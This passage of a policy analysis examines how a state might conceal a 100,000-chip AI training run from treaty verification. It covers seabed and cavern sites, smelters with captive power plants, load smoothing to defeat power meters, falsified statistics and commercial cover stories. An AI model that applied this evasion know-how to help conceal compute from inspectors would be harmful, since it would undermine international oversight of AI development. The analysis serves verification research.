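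None of this rules out a training cluster at the site. However, the case for one currently rests on what the site could contain, and the public evidence gives no reason to think the site is more likely to hold one than other large bases.

### Under the sea

Underwater data centers are the most extreme kind of protected site. The machines sit in sealed steel containers on the seabed, and a cable to shore carries power and data. China leads in commercial use. The company Highlander runs one cluster off the island of Hainan and another, only partly submerged, near Shanghai. The Shanghai site was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026. The Hainan plan calls for 100 modules with a combined 2 exaFLOPS, or 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If those are 16-bit operations, the finished project would have about 2% of the computing power of the small case.

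Cooling and power would be the easy parts of running a data center underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that 100,000 H100s with their networking would draw about 150 MW, well within what existing submarine cables carry. In Project Natick, Microsoft's trial off Orkney and California, cooling used only 3% of the power. Fewer than 1% of the servers in the Orkney capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, apparently because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside. But those servers had no GPUs, and Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024.

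Repairs are the main obstacle. Technicians cannot reach a failed part until a ship lifts the whole container. A calm nitrogen atmosphere does little to prevent failures in optical connections, which are among the most common sources of trouble in AI clusters. If interruptions occurred at Llama 3's rate and each one permanently disabled a server of eight chips, a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would lose about a third of its chips. This is an upper limit, because many interruptions come from software or go away after a restart. But it explains why the paper expects an operator to need either very difficult underwater maintenance or massive redundancy.

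Once running, an undersea cluster would be hard to find. If it were spread over 75 to 100 containers in open water with a decent current, its heat would be indistinguishable from natural variation at the surface. Its transformers would hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect them, mostly inside China's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make the same noise. Installation would be harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables of the right size. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. China has its own and would not need foreign help, but analysts already watch those yards for submarines. Repair ships returning to the same patch of sea could also reveal the site.

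The paper does not estimate the total cost of building at sea. It says that work at sea, such as laying cable and lowering containers, would probably be the largest extra cost compared with building on land, and it concludes that only a rich state that cared more about concealment than efficiency would do it. It describes underground sites and disguised industrial buildings as more likely choices, mainly because people can walk into them.

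### The price of protection, and how it would fail

Cost would not prevent China from burying a cluster. At $500 per cubic meter, a generous allowance for a finished cavern in hard rock, the small case's 300,000 cubic meters would cost $150 million. Its chips would cost $2.5 billion at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, so the cavern would add 6% to the chip bill. Even at $1,500 per cubic meter, it would add only 18%. These percentages are the same for the large case.

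Construction time is a much bigger problem. Horinger took 34 months on open ground, with good access and no secrecy. Digging, extra ground support and a protected cooling system could plausibly add one or two years. If the single-site record keeps doubling every seven months, it would more than triple during a one-year delay and grow about elevenfold during a two-year delay. A hidden cluster planned to be unusually large could therefore be of ordinary size by the time it ran.

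The state could reduce this problem by digging early and buying the chips last, but it would then have to guess how much power and cooling they would need. A site designed for today's Ascends could not support the same computing power with 950DTs, which may need about 70% more electricity. An ordinary data center can routinely add cooling towers, but enlarging a secret site's water tunnels would bring back the trucks and risk detection.

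If such a project fails, the most likely reason is that somebody saw it being built. Detection is far from certain in the small case, especially if the state starts with an old mine or tunnel beside a big river and passes the work off as something dull. Foreign analysts may still notice a large guarded excavation with a heavy power supply, put it on a list of suspicious sites and argue for years about what it is. That could be acceptable to a Chinese planner in peacetime, but much less so under a treaty with inspections, where one unexplained site is enough to start a dispute.

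The large case would be harder to hide. It would need hundreds of truckloads of rubble a day, a major river and more than a gigawatt of power, all at a guarded site with no obvious economic purpose. The Third Front suggests that the project could fail even if nobody noticed it, because the leadership could lose interest or change its view of the threat when the cavern was half dug and the chips had already been taken from companies that had been using them.

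## Hiding the power draw among heavy industrial users

An aluminum smelter, unlike a mountain base, has an ordinary reason to draw a gigawatt of electricity. Some steelworks and chemical plants also draw hundreds of megawatts day and night, and many have their own power stations. If the state put its chips inside such a plant, the high-voltage lines and substation would already be there, with an innocent explanation that predates the AI boom.

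The best-known version of this idea comes from Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. In an October 2024 podcast, he mentioned a Chinese aluminum mill that draws more than 5 GW and doubted that outsiders could tell if it switched from making aluminum to training AI. He said China could easily build ten other mills to replace the lost metal. He was speaking off the cuff and gave no sources, but he was right that a gigawatt is small by Chinese standards. The country uses about 10 trillion kWh a year, an average of 1,140 GW. The large case would add 0.1% to that with H100s and 0.2% with the Ascend chips now at Horinger. But the chips would be a large part of the load at the particular plant where they were hidden.

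### How large a smelter would have to be

A smelter makes aluminum by running an electric current through molten salt that contains dissolved alumina, a refined form of the ore. Modern Chinese smelters need about 13.5 MWh for each tonne of metal. In a year, the large case would use as much electricity as a smelter producing

1,300 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 13.5 MWh per tonne ≈ 840,000 tonnes.

That smelter would be large but not extraordinary, producing a little under 2% of the roughly 45 million tonnes of aluminum China makes each year. At the same power use per tonne, Patel's 5 GW mill would produce 3.2 million tonnes a year, about twice as much as Alba in Bahrain, one of the largest single-site smelters in the world. He may have meant a group of neighboring plants.

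Operators connect a smelter's cells in series, in long rows called *potlines*. A large modern potline might run 500,000 amperes through 300 cells at about 4 volts each, or 600 MW in total. The table uses this figure for comparison.

| Hardware | Small case: equivalent aluminum output | Small case: share of one potline | Large case: equivalent aluminum output | Large case: number of potlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
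| Nvidia H100 | 84,000 t/year | 22% | 0.84 million t/year | 2.2 |
| Ascend 910C and 910B | 136,000 t/year | 35% | 1.4 million t/year | 3.5 |
| Ascend 950DT (projected) | 234,000 t/year | 60% | 2.3 million t/year | 6 |

The Ascend rows include only the computers' power, so cooling would raise them somewhat. Even with cooling, the small case would use less power than a large potline. An older line with 200 cells at 300,000 amperes draws 240 MW, and closing it would free about enough power for today's Ascends. The large case would use most or all of a major smelter's power.

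### Power stations inside the factory fence

A *captive power plant* supplies one industrial user directly, sending little or no power through the public grid. China's aluminum industry relies heavily on these plants. Weiqiao, one of the largest producers, ran smelters in Shandong province for years on its own coal-fired power stations and grid, separate from the national grid.

A site with its own generators is attractive for a hidden run because no utility keeps a customer account for it. Koopmanschap and Barten class power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation, and the utility may have no data on such a site to hand over. Many Chinese coal-fired stations also have spare capacity, because on average they produce only about half of what they could in a year.

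Extra generation needs extra coal. At a typical 300 grams of standard coal per kWh, the large case would require about 9,400 tonnes a day if it used H100s, or roughly one more long coal train daily. The small case would require 940 tonnes a day, which would be hard to notice among a big industrial complex's normal deliveries. If the chips replaced an industrial load of the same size, coal use would not change.

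### What else a working smelter shows

Someone with access to utility records would look for a high load that stays nearly constant day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that other electricity users also have this pattern. They include factories that run continuous processes and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and as much as 500 MW at a single site. An analyst therefore can't tell from the amount of electricity a plant uses whether it is producing metal, producing chlorine or training AI models.

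An observer can tell a smelter from a data center by the traffic at the gate. Each tonne of aluminum takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina and nearly half a tonne of carbon anodes, which burn away in the cells. A smelter that used as much power as the large case would need about 4,500 tonnes of alumina a day and would ship out 2,300 tonnes of metal. In 30-tonne trucks, that is 150 loads in and nearly 80 out a day. A data center would have almost none of this traffic. A smelter's cells also release carbon dioxide and fluorine compounds, and these emissions would stop if a data center replaced the smelter.

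The site's heat would change as well. Roughly half of a smelter's electricity goes into splitting the alumina, and the rest escapes as heat, mostly through roof vents on potrooms that can be a kilometer long. A data center drawing the same power would give off about twice as much heat, at a much lower temperature. It would need chillers or cooling towers, which potrooms lack because they are cooled by air rising through the building. An infrared satellite that could make out individual buildings might show a long, hot roof going cold while a bank of cooling equipment appeared beside it.

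This evidence is strongest against a smelter that has stopped smelting. If the plant keeps most of its potlines running, the trucks, fumes and hot roofs remain, and the analyst has only some extra cooling to explain. Extra cooling would be weak evidence at a chemical works or a large power station, since both normally have cooling towers. If a complex already rejects several hundred megawatts of heat, the heat added by the small case could fall within the twofold error of Epoch AI's cooling-based power estimates.

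### Power that swings within seconds

Synchronous training also makes a site's power demand swing. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results, and because they all pause together, the whole site's demand falls at once. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the problem with production data. The swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, and they recur anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

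*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an estimate for exactly the small case. An H100 draws 700 W when busy and about 100 W when idle, and the power supplies lose a tenth of what passes through them, so 100,000 chips swing by

(700 W − 100 W) ÷ 0.9 × 100,000 ≈ 67 MW.

This assumes that every chip drops all the way to idle. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper about a power-smoothing device, estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. That 28 MW drop scales to 56 MW for the small case. The large case would swing by around 600 MW.

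Generators cannot follow changes like that. Even a fast gas turbine may need a minute to change its output by 10 or 20 MW, according to Jensen and colleagues. A big public grid spreads the disturbance across thousands of machines, but fluctuations at certain frequencies can still do harm. Choukse and colleagues found most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, close to the frequencies at which long transmission lines and turbine-generators naturally oscillate. In January 2019, a faulty power station in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW until operators took the unit out of service. Jensen and colleagues write that the disturbance damaged generators hundreds of miles away, but Choukse and colleagues say it caused no serious disruption.

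A captive power plant would keep the run out of the utility's records, but it would make the problem worse. Choukse and colleagues warn that isolated grids are especially vulnerable, and a swing of 67 MW would put the generators at risk in a private system with only a handful of turbines. A smelter is also a poor match because its potlines draw a very steady current. The swings would stand out less at a steelworks with electric arc furnaces, where demand is already erratic.

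Smoothing the load is possible and fairly cheap. Choukse and colleagues wrote software that gives the chips pointless calculations to do during pauses. It slowed training by less than 5% but tied up many ordinary processors. Nvidia's GB200 chips can instead hold their own power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of maximum, this raised total energy use by 10.5%. For the small case, assuming H100-like power figures, that would mean about 14 MW of extra power and heat, and roughly $3 million of electricity over 90 days at 10 cents per kWh.

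Batteries in or near the racks waste much less. Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype for about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, the small case would need $46 million of equipment, less than 2% of what its chips cost. The prototype uses lithium iron phosphate batteries, which China makes in enormous quantities. It is tiny compared with a real cluster, but large operators already smooth their loads by other means. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that adds nearly 800 W of load per GB200 when needed. Operators have good reasons to smooth their loads even when they have nothing to hide, because utilities limit how fast a customer's demand may change.

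*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed in simulations that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect synchronous training, and that evading it is expensive. But someone has to attach that meter to the site's supply. Without access, a foreign government's best hope of detecting power swings would be an unsmoothed run of the large case on the public grid. Those swings would be about three times as strong as the Florida disturbance and might register on instruments far away. The operator would want to prevent them even with nothing to hide, so the swings will probably matter more to Chinese engineers than to foreign analysts.

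### Replacing an industrial load or adding to it

The state could close part of a factory and use its electricity to run the chips, as Patel imagined, or keep the factory running and add the chips beside it.

Replacing a smelter's load with chips means losing the aluminum that the electricity would have produced. At an assumed price of $2,500 a tonne, 840,000 tonnes of aluminum sell for $2.1 billion a year. The plant would save perhaps $1,000 a tonne on alumina and anodes, which leaves a loss of about $1.3 billion a year, including the value of the electricity the chips would use. That is around 5% of the large case's $25 billion chip bill. The small case would lose a tenth as much metal, and its loss would be the same percentage of its chip bill.

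Closing a smelter to free up its power may do more damage through lost secrecy than through lost metal. Thousands of people work at a large smelter, and its suppliers and customers would notice within days that it had stopped buying alumina or delivering metal. Commodity analysts around the world also follow individual Chinese smelters, because closures move the aluminum price. Beijing caps smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year, and the industry has nearly reached the cap, so China has little room to simply build more mills, as Patel says it would. The government could raise the cap, but that would be a public decision, and the new mills would be visible too. Using a smelter that had already closed for commercial reasons would avoid most of these problems, but someone would have to explain why the site was drawing power again.

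A plant can keep producing metal after chips are added to its site, but the chips need additional power. A captive power station with unused capacity could probably support the small case. The large case would need new generating units or a new grid connection at nearly every site, and the plants' existing size would do little to explain these additions.

In both variants, the state could reuse only part of the smelter. A smelter's rectifiers turn grid electricity into direct current for one long circuit, at over 1,000 volts and hundreds of thousands of amperes. A data center has to divide its power among thousands of racks, through transformers, switchgear, backup supplies and distribution units, and the state would have to install most of that equipment new. Potrooms also have strong magnetic fields and conductive carbon dust, both bad for electronics, so the servers would have to go into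 a separate building or a potroom that crews had stripped and sealed.

At an assumed round figure of $2,000 per kilowatt, electrical and cooling equipment for the small case would cost $260 million, about a tenth of its chip bill. An open data center would need the same equipment, so little of that spending is due to hiding. Poor fiber links would matter as little here as at a military base, and laying a cable in an industrial district is routine.

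The conversion could be quick. xAI says it took 122 days to put the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster into a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Patel thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data center in six months. Horinger took 34 months, though Huawei opened it hall by hall and may not have been in any hurry. For the small case in an existing building, six months to a year and a half seems reasonable, much faster than digging a cavern. Gas turbines can give such a site away, as in Memphis, where anyone flying over could count them outside the building.

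### An easy place to build and a hard place to defend

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* ranks ordinary industrial buildings as an easier hiding place than the seabed, and suggests they are easier even than underground sites. Equipment can arrive in normal shipments, staff can come and go unnoticed, and construction leaves fewer signs than a fleet of cable ships. The paper adds that such sites may be easier to detect once they are built. This judgment appears in its conclusion and is not based on a study of factories, but it fits the evidence about cooling. A cavern project is most exposed during digging, whereas a factory conversion could pass for maintenance but would leave its cooling equipment in the open for as long as the chips run.

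The disguise would also fail at the first visit, because an inspector could tell smelting cells from servers within a few minutes. Unlike a military base, a smelter has no military secrets that would justify turning inspectors away. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. That works for declared data centers, but nobody could apply it to every factory in China, so inspectors would first need a reason to choose this one. Under an agreement without inspections of suspect sites, they might never get in.

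### What Chinese electricity figures can reveal

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes looking for unauthorized data centers through their energy use, with either grid data that spies obtain or devices that measure the grid directly. As a precedent, it cites economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported GDP and suspected that officials had exaggerated growth. According to a leaked American cable, Li Keqiang, the future premier, said in 2007 that he preferred to follow electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because the GDP figures were "man-made".

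The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because those economists were looking for errors of whole percentage points across an entire economy. China's electricity use has lately grown by about 500 billion kWh a year, enough to match the annual consumption of the large case, on H100s, roughly every eight days. Officials publish monthly totals for provinces and broad sectors but not for individual plants. In a province that uses 500 billion kWh a year, about as much as Inner Mongolia, the large case would add 2% and the small case 0.2%, and ordinary growth would hide either increase.

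Comparing electricity use with output is a more sensitive test. If officials booked the large case's power under aluminum, the industry's apparent consumption would rise from 13.5 to about 13.75 MWh per tonne, when it normally falls slightly each year. A careful analyst might notice, but older plants coming back into use or a change in reporting rules would have the same effect. The small case would raise the figure by only 0.025 MWh per tonne.

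Records for a single site would be far more useful, but a foreign intelligence service would have to steal them. They would show when the load changed and whether power use still matched the amount of metal shipped, but not how much training took place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* predicts that an accurate energy measurement could yield a reasonable estimate of a site's computing, but only for someone who knows which chips are inside. Scher and Thiergart expect power to become a poorer clue over time because computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, though Huawei's newest chips seem to be an exception to that trend.

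### Bitcoin mining after the 2021 ban

Banned computers have already drawn a large amount of power from China's grid. They belonged to Bitcoin miners, who run specialized machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles for payment. The authorities began closing mines in spring 2021 and banned mining nationwide that September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where miners are, put China's share of world mining at about 75% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. Its estimate fell to zero in July 2021 but was back at 22% by September, and it was 21% in January 2022. Reuters reported in November 2025 that another source, Hashrate Index, put the share at 14%.

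The zero was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge group works from the internet addresses that miners use when they connect to pools, which combine the work of many machines and divide the earnings. It concluded that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped and had hidden behind foreign proxy servers until the crackdown eased. The whole network drew somewhere between 10 and 16 GW in those years, so a fifth of it would be 2 to 3 GW, more than the large case would need with H100s. (Patel also mentions an estimate of 10 GW of mining around the Three Gorges Dam at one time. That would exceed even a generous estimate for all of China in April 2021.)

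To find miners, Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for tip-offs, and power companies looked for customers with unusual consumption. In Jiangsu province, the telecommunications regulator searched for traffic to mining pools and found about 4,500 internet addresses with a combined consumption of 260,000 kWh a day. That is 11 MW, or an average of 2.4 kW per address, about the draw of one or two machines. Satellites could not detect sites that small, which draw thousands of times less power than the 10 MW at which satellite detection has worked.

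A much larger operation shows that a Chinese city government can hide a load the size of the small case in its statistics for years. In Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, a mining company reportedly ran more than 160,000 machines and at one point used about a tenth of the city's electricity. At a little over a kilowatt per machine, it drew roughly as much power as the small case. According to Chinese state media, the city's party secretary, Xiao Yi, had officials invent statistical reports and reclassify the electricity use to cover it up. Corruption investigators exposed him, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023. The building itself was not secret, since most of the mining took place before the national ban and the company presented itself as an ordinary computing business.

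The miners who survived the ban had advantages that a pooled run would lack. They could split up into thousands of small sites, and the owners of small hydroelectric stations were happy to sell them surplus power. When the police closed one mine, the others carried on. With a synchronous run at a single factory, one discovery would expose the whole project. But the power companies, police and regulators who hunted the miners would cooperate with a state project. A training run can also finish without sending any messages abroad, whereas foreign researchers could estimate China's share of mining only because miners have to stay connected to their pools.

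## Passing the effort off as ordinary commercial computing

The state could leave the cluster in plain view as a cloud company's site or a province's computing center, and reserve it for one training run. An inspector would expect to find servers in a data center, whereas servers in a smelter would reveal the secret immediately. Because this approach hides only the cluster's purpose, it needs no tunnels or borrowed substations, and the chips run as efficiently as in any other data center of the same design. Secrecy would depend on a believable account of who is using the chips.

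### How many sites it could pass for

The usual count of China's AI data centers is "more than 250", which includes those finished or under construction by mid-2024. *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the nonprofit SCSP, which focuses on competition with China, takes that number from a government-affiliated institute. Liu (2024), in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, attributes it to China Telecom's research institute. Strider's own search of open sources found 207 centers, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Two of the 207 are outside China, in Indonesia and the Philippines.

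Most of these are far too small to pass for the pooled run. Strider and SCSP found stated capacities for 94 of the operating centers, totaling 350 EFLOPS. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents per EFLOPS, those centers average roughly 3,700 each, and the small case is 27 times as large. In March 2025, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) announced that the capital's biggest single cluster had just passed 10 EFLOPS, a tenth of the small case.

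Sites have grown quickly since then. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the first Chinese-made cluster with 100,000 AI cards, which debuted publicly in July, though the cards are probably equivalent to fewer than 100,000 H100s. In August the energy company Envision opened a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. New data centers in the west are supposed to draw less than 1.2 times the power their computers use. At that ratio, 2 GW would leave about 1.7 GW for the computers, enough for some 800,000 H100-equivalents if the campus used the Ascend chips now at Horinger. The campus may take years to fill.

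Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports an official count of 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025. The small case would therefore be one of a few dozen similar sites at most, and probably fewer, since even Huawei's Horinger site is about a fifth smaller than the small case. The large case would be one of the biggest AI sites in the country, and analysts would certainly watch it. The cover could survive that attention as long as they accepted the stated owner and use.

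### Announced, installed and used

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a possible "dark pool" of Chinese computing, in a story The Star reprinted as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The 6,000 comes from dividing an official total of 1,882 EFLOPS by the capacity of the Chinese machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The article says the two figures are not directly comparable. The Top500 uses a more demanding kind of arithmetic, and the article converts the official total to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by that standard. Chinese institutions have also stopped submitting their best machines, and most commercial AI centers have no reason to enter a ranking of scientific supercomputers.

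The official total was also public. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, announced it at a press conference, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). But the ministry does not publish a list of sites with their chips and users, which an analyst would need.

The total has since risen to 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,592 at the end of September, according to WAM's *China’s digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026). At this pace of 407 EFLOPS in three months, China adds as much capacity as the small case requires about every three weeks, and as much as the large case requires in a little over seven months, so nobody could find a missing 100 EFLOPS in the national statistics. If China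 meets the target in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), the large case would be a tenth of the national total.

Changes of unit make the figures even harder to use. Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS, yet the total for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS, an increase too large to come from six months of new installations. The older series appears to count 32-bit operations and the newer one 16-bit operations, of which an H100 can do about 15 times as many per second. Strider and SCSP's headline total of 750 EFLOPS is hard to use for another reason, which is that it counts projects at their full planned size, including some that may take five to ten years to reach it.

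Installed chips may also stand idle. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* (2025) reported that the market for renting AI chips had collapsed after a rush of speculative building. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeated a claim in Chinese local media that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34% to 41% of racks in use at three large western clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei. Many western centers were storing data instead of computing. Local officials had built for the subsidies without lining up clients, and fast network connections to eastern China were expensive. Software was also an obstacle, because government-built centers often have to use domestic chips, which work only with certain models, as a former manager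 at the AI company SenseTime explained in South China Morning Post's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024).

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The ministry put average utilization of all computing facilities at 71.4% in June. A senior vice president of the chipmaker Moore Threads told Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, that demand exceeded supply. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT, also describes computing as scarce in China. However, The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, published in May, describes many idle centers. These accounts are compatible if big clusters of good chips are full while small centers in inconvenient locations have older chips that few customers can use.

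If the ministry's figure held for AI chips alone, 29% of them, or about 740,000 H100-equivalents, would be unused. That would be enough for the small case seven times over, but most of these chips are probably in centers unsuited to large training runs. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2025) estimates that training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end cards. It considers centers of around 0.1 EFLOPS suitable for adapting finished models and running them. To use the idle chips for one run, the state would have to move them to a single site or link many sites.

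Idle centers are more useful as a cover story. A large, unnamed tenant moving into a half-empty computing park would be welcome locally and wouldn't surprise outsiders. Hanso writes that builders in Zhongwei now get their rewards only after finding clients and installing equipment, so local officials would have little reason to question a tenant who wanted the whole building.

### A known building with an unknown tenant

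Baker and colleagues distinguish between making sure a country has no hidden data centers and accounting for what its known ones are doing. Satellites help mainly with the first. But searching for hidden data centers won't expose a training effort disguised as commercial computing, because it runs in a building that is already known.

A site gives off the same heat whether its chips are training a shopping assistant or a model for the intelligence services. Swings in power use, if the operator doesn't smooth them out, might show that a site is training a model instead of answering users, but not whose model it is. In a cloud data center, the operator can reassign thousands of machines from one customer to another by changing software settings, without any truck traffic or construction that would be visible in satellite images.

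404 Media reported that even in the United States, Epoch AI may not know how much of a site each tenant uses. A Chinese operator could exploit this uncertainty by using part of a site to serve real customers, who would truthfully describe an ordinary cloud service.

Baker and colleagues propose several ways to check how known sites are used. Security features in the chips could log their work, devices on the network cables could record traffic between them, and power meters could show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done. A secret 90-day run would then leave a large amount of computing unexplained unless the operator invented another job of the same size. All these tools need China's cooperation, and the researchers expect the technical ones to be easy to get around until they are developed much further.

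An agreement with such checks would turn the main advantage of commercial cover into a weakness. Inspectors would ask to monitor large, well-known AI data centers first, so the state's secret run would be in one of the places they watch. Without an agreement, outsiders have only images, public records and whatever their spies can learn.

### What the cover story has to withstand

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the three big telecom operators all publish accounts for investors. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the small case would cost

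100,000 × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $430 million

over 90 days, and the large case $4.3 billion. Alibaba's cloud division took in about $5.6 billion in the quarter to September 2025. A company that size could report $430 million as sales to government and business customers without much comment, but not $4.3 billion. If the state paid nothing, the accounts would show chips and electricity bills with no matching income. Huawei and ByteDance are not listed on a stock exchange, which makes them easier partners. A provincial state-owned company would also do. Caixin's *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026) describes local governments using subsidies and special bonds to build AI centers, so one more center that loses money would look normal.

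Ordinary centers also leave many public records, including tenders, company registrations and announcements. Strider and SCSP used open sources to identify 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers behind the 207 centers. For one center in Chengdu, they found the names of the founding companies, the size of the investment (about $1.5 billion) and 49 foreign software programs in use there. The state can keep new contracts out of public databases, but a large site whose records suddenly stop would attract attention. If the army is the real customer, military procurement records could also expose the effort.

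Local governments like to boast about their computing centers. CAICT's report describes a center in Ningbo with more than 40 client organizations and over 80% of its capacity in use, and another in Dalian that has served 174 research teams and 55 companies. The operators of a center reserved for one secret customer would have to invent such figures or publish none. Inventing clients is risky because a journalist could try to contact them. Publishing nothing is safer, because many unsuccessful centers have no good figures to publish.

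The government's own monitoring may be a bigger problem. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced in September that it now coordinates monitoring of computing power nationwide. In spring, a national platform was already connected to 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS make one EFLOPS), according to CGTN (2026). A big cluster that ran at full load for months without a known customer would puzzle officials who didn't know about the effort. The state could enter false data or leave the site unconnected, as about 27% of capacity was then. But a foreign intelligence service that broke into the platform could compare its entries with satellite estimates and list the sites that didn't match.

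Engineers are the hardest group to fool. Guards, electricians and most technicians can work in a data center without knowing what the tenant is doing. But when a training run on 100,000 chips keeps crashing, the tenant's engineers, the cloud operator's staff and the chipmaker have to study the failures together. They would soon know the size of the job and probably what kind of model it was. Baker and colleagues think the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Each company that contributes chips or staff adds people who know about the effort, and some will be annoyed about losing their own projects.

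### What the displaced customers lose

The efficiency loss can be close to zero, because the state would be using a normal data center for what it was built to do. The main loss is the computing that companies would otherwise have used. An open national project would take the same chips, so secrecy causes very little of this loss. Secrecy does make it harder to explain the shortage to the affected companies or compensate them.

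The small case would take 3.9% of China's AI computing and the large case 39%, based on the official September total. The effect on rental prices depends on how much customers cut back as prices rise. The table assumes that every withdrawn chip was in use, that no replacements arrive during the run, and that a 1% rise in price reduces demand by either 1% or 0.5%. The last column shows how long a 90-day training job elsewhere in China would take if the shortage were spread evenly.

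| | Share of stock | Price rise if customers cut back easily (1%) | Price rise if they cut back reluctantly (0.5%) | Length of a 90-day job elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small case | 3.9% | 4% | 8% | 94 days |
| Large case | 39% | 63% | 165% | 147 days |

These figures show the rough scale and are not a forecast. Idle chips would limit the price rise, but many companies keep most of their chips for themselves, so the open rental market is smaller than the national stock. If that market held a third of the total and the small case drew all its chips from it, prices would rise by 13% to 28%. With Zakaria's lower estimate of the chips inside China, the large case would more than double prices even if customers cut back easily.

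Even so, an outsider could hardly trace a price rise to the small case, because Chinese demand is growing very fast and export controls could also explain higher prices. Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) quotes a China Telecom researcher who expects demand to grow nearly tenfold a year for the next two or three years.

Model releases would suffer more if the state took chips from developers who were already using them for training. If all the chips for the small case came from those China openly uses for training, the state would have to take nearly four-fifths of them, by Corvino's estimate. Several leading developers would then miss their release dates at about the same time, and foreign analysts follow those releases closely. A careful planner would instead divert new chips before they reached customers. The small case would take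 about three weeks of growth in China's stock of chips, and buyers would see only late deliveries.

The large case would absorb more than seven months of growth. If the state took working chips instead, most would have to come from services that answer users, since all known training uses only about an eighth as many chips. China had 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025. The public would notice slower chatbots, higher prices and usage limits across several companies within days, but wouldn't know the reason for them.

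All these estimates assume 90 days. Moving chips, setting up the cluster and running trials could easily take another 90 days, which would double the rent and keep customers waiting for half a year.

### Telling a national run from a company's own

Strider and SCSP looked for links between China's AI data centers and its armed forces. They examined 318 owners, operators and suppliers along with their parent companies, 856 organizations in all, and found that 88 had ties to the military, the defense industry or entities under American sanctions. They conclude that the Chinese army is a "central beneficiary" of the building program. That may be true, but the ties cannot show how much computing the army uses. A company counts as having ties if it is a registered military supplier, a category that covers a wide range of ordinary business.

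Military links are also too common to identify a secret run. Suppose exactly one of the 42 large clusters were reserved for the run and certain to have a military link. If a tenth of the others also had one, finding a link at a cluster would raise the chance that it was the secret one from 2% to 20%. But a large center usually involves several organizations. If each center involved four, and each organization had a one-in-ten chance of a link, about a third of ordinary centers would have at least one, and finding a link would raise the chance to only about 7%. The army can also be an acknowledged customer without any secret national project. The Chengdu center, for example, openly advertises services for the armed forces, including drone development and data analysis for combat.

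State ownership is no better a clue. State-owned China Telecom trained a family of models with up to a trillion parameters on domestic chips in Shanghai, and China Mobile has trained a 200-billion-parameter model. Both companies publicize this work. It is therefore normal for a state-owned operator to run a large cluster at full load for three months.

A clearer difference might appear after the run. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training normally wants to release a model, sell access to it or improve its own products, so it would be odd if a cluster the size of the small case trained for months and nothing followed. That would not be proof, since companies abandon failed runs and keep some models for internal use, and it would come too late for anyone who wanted to stop the run.

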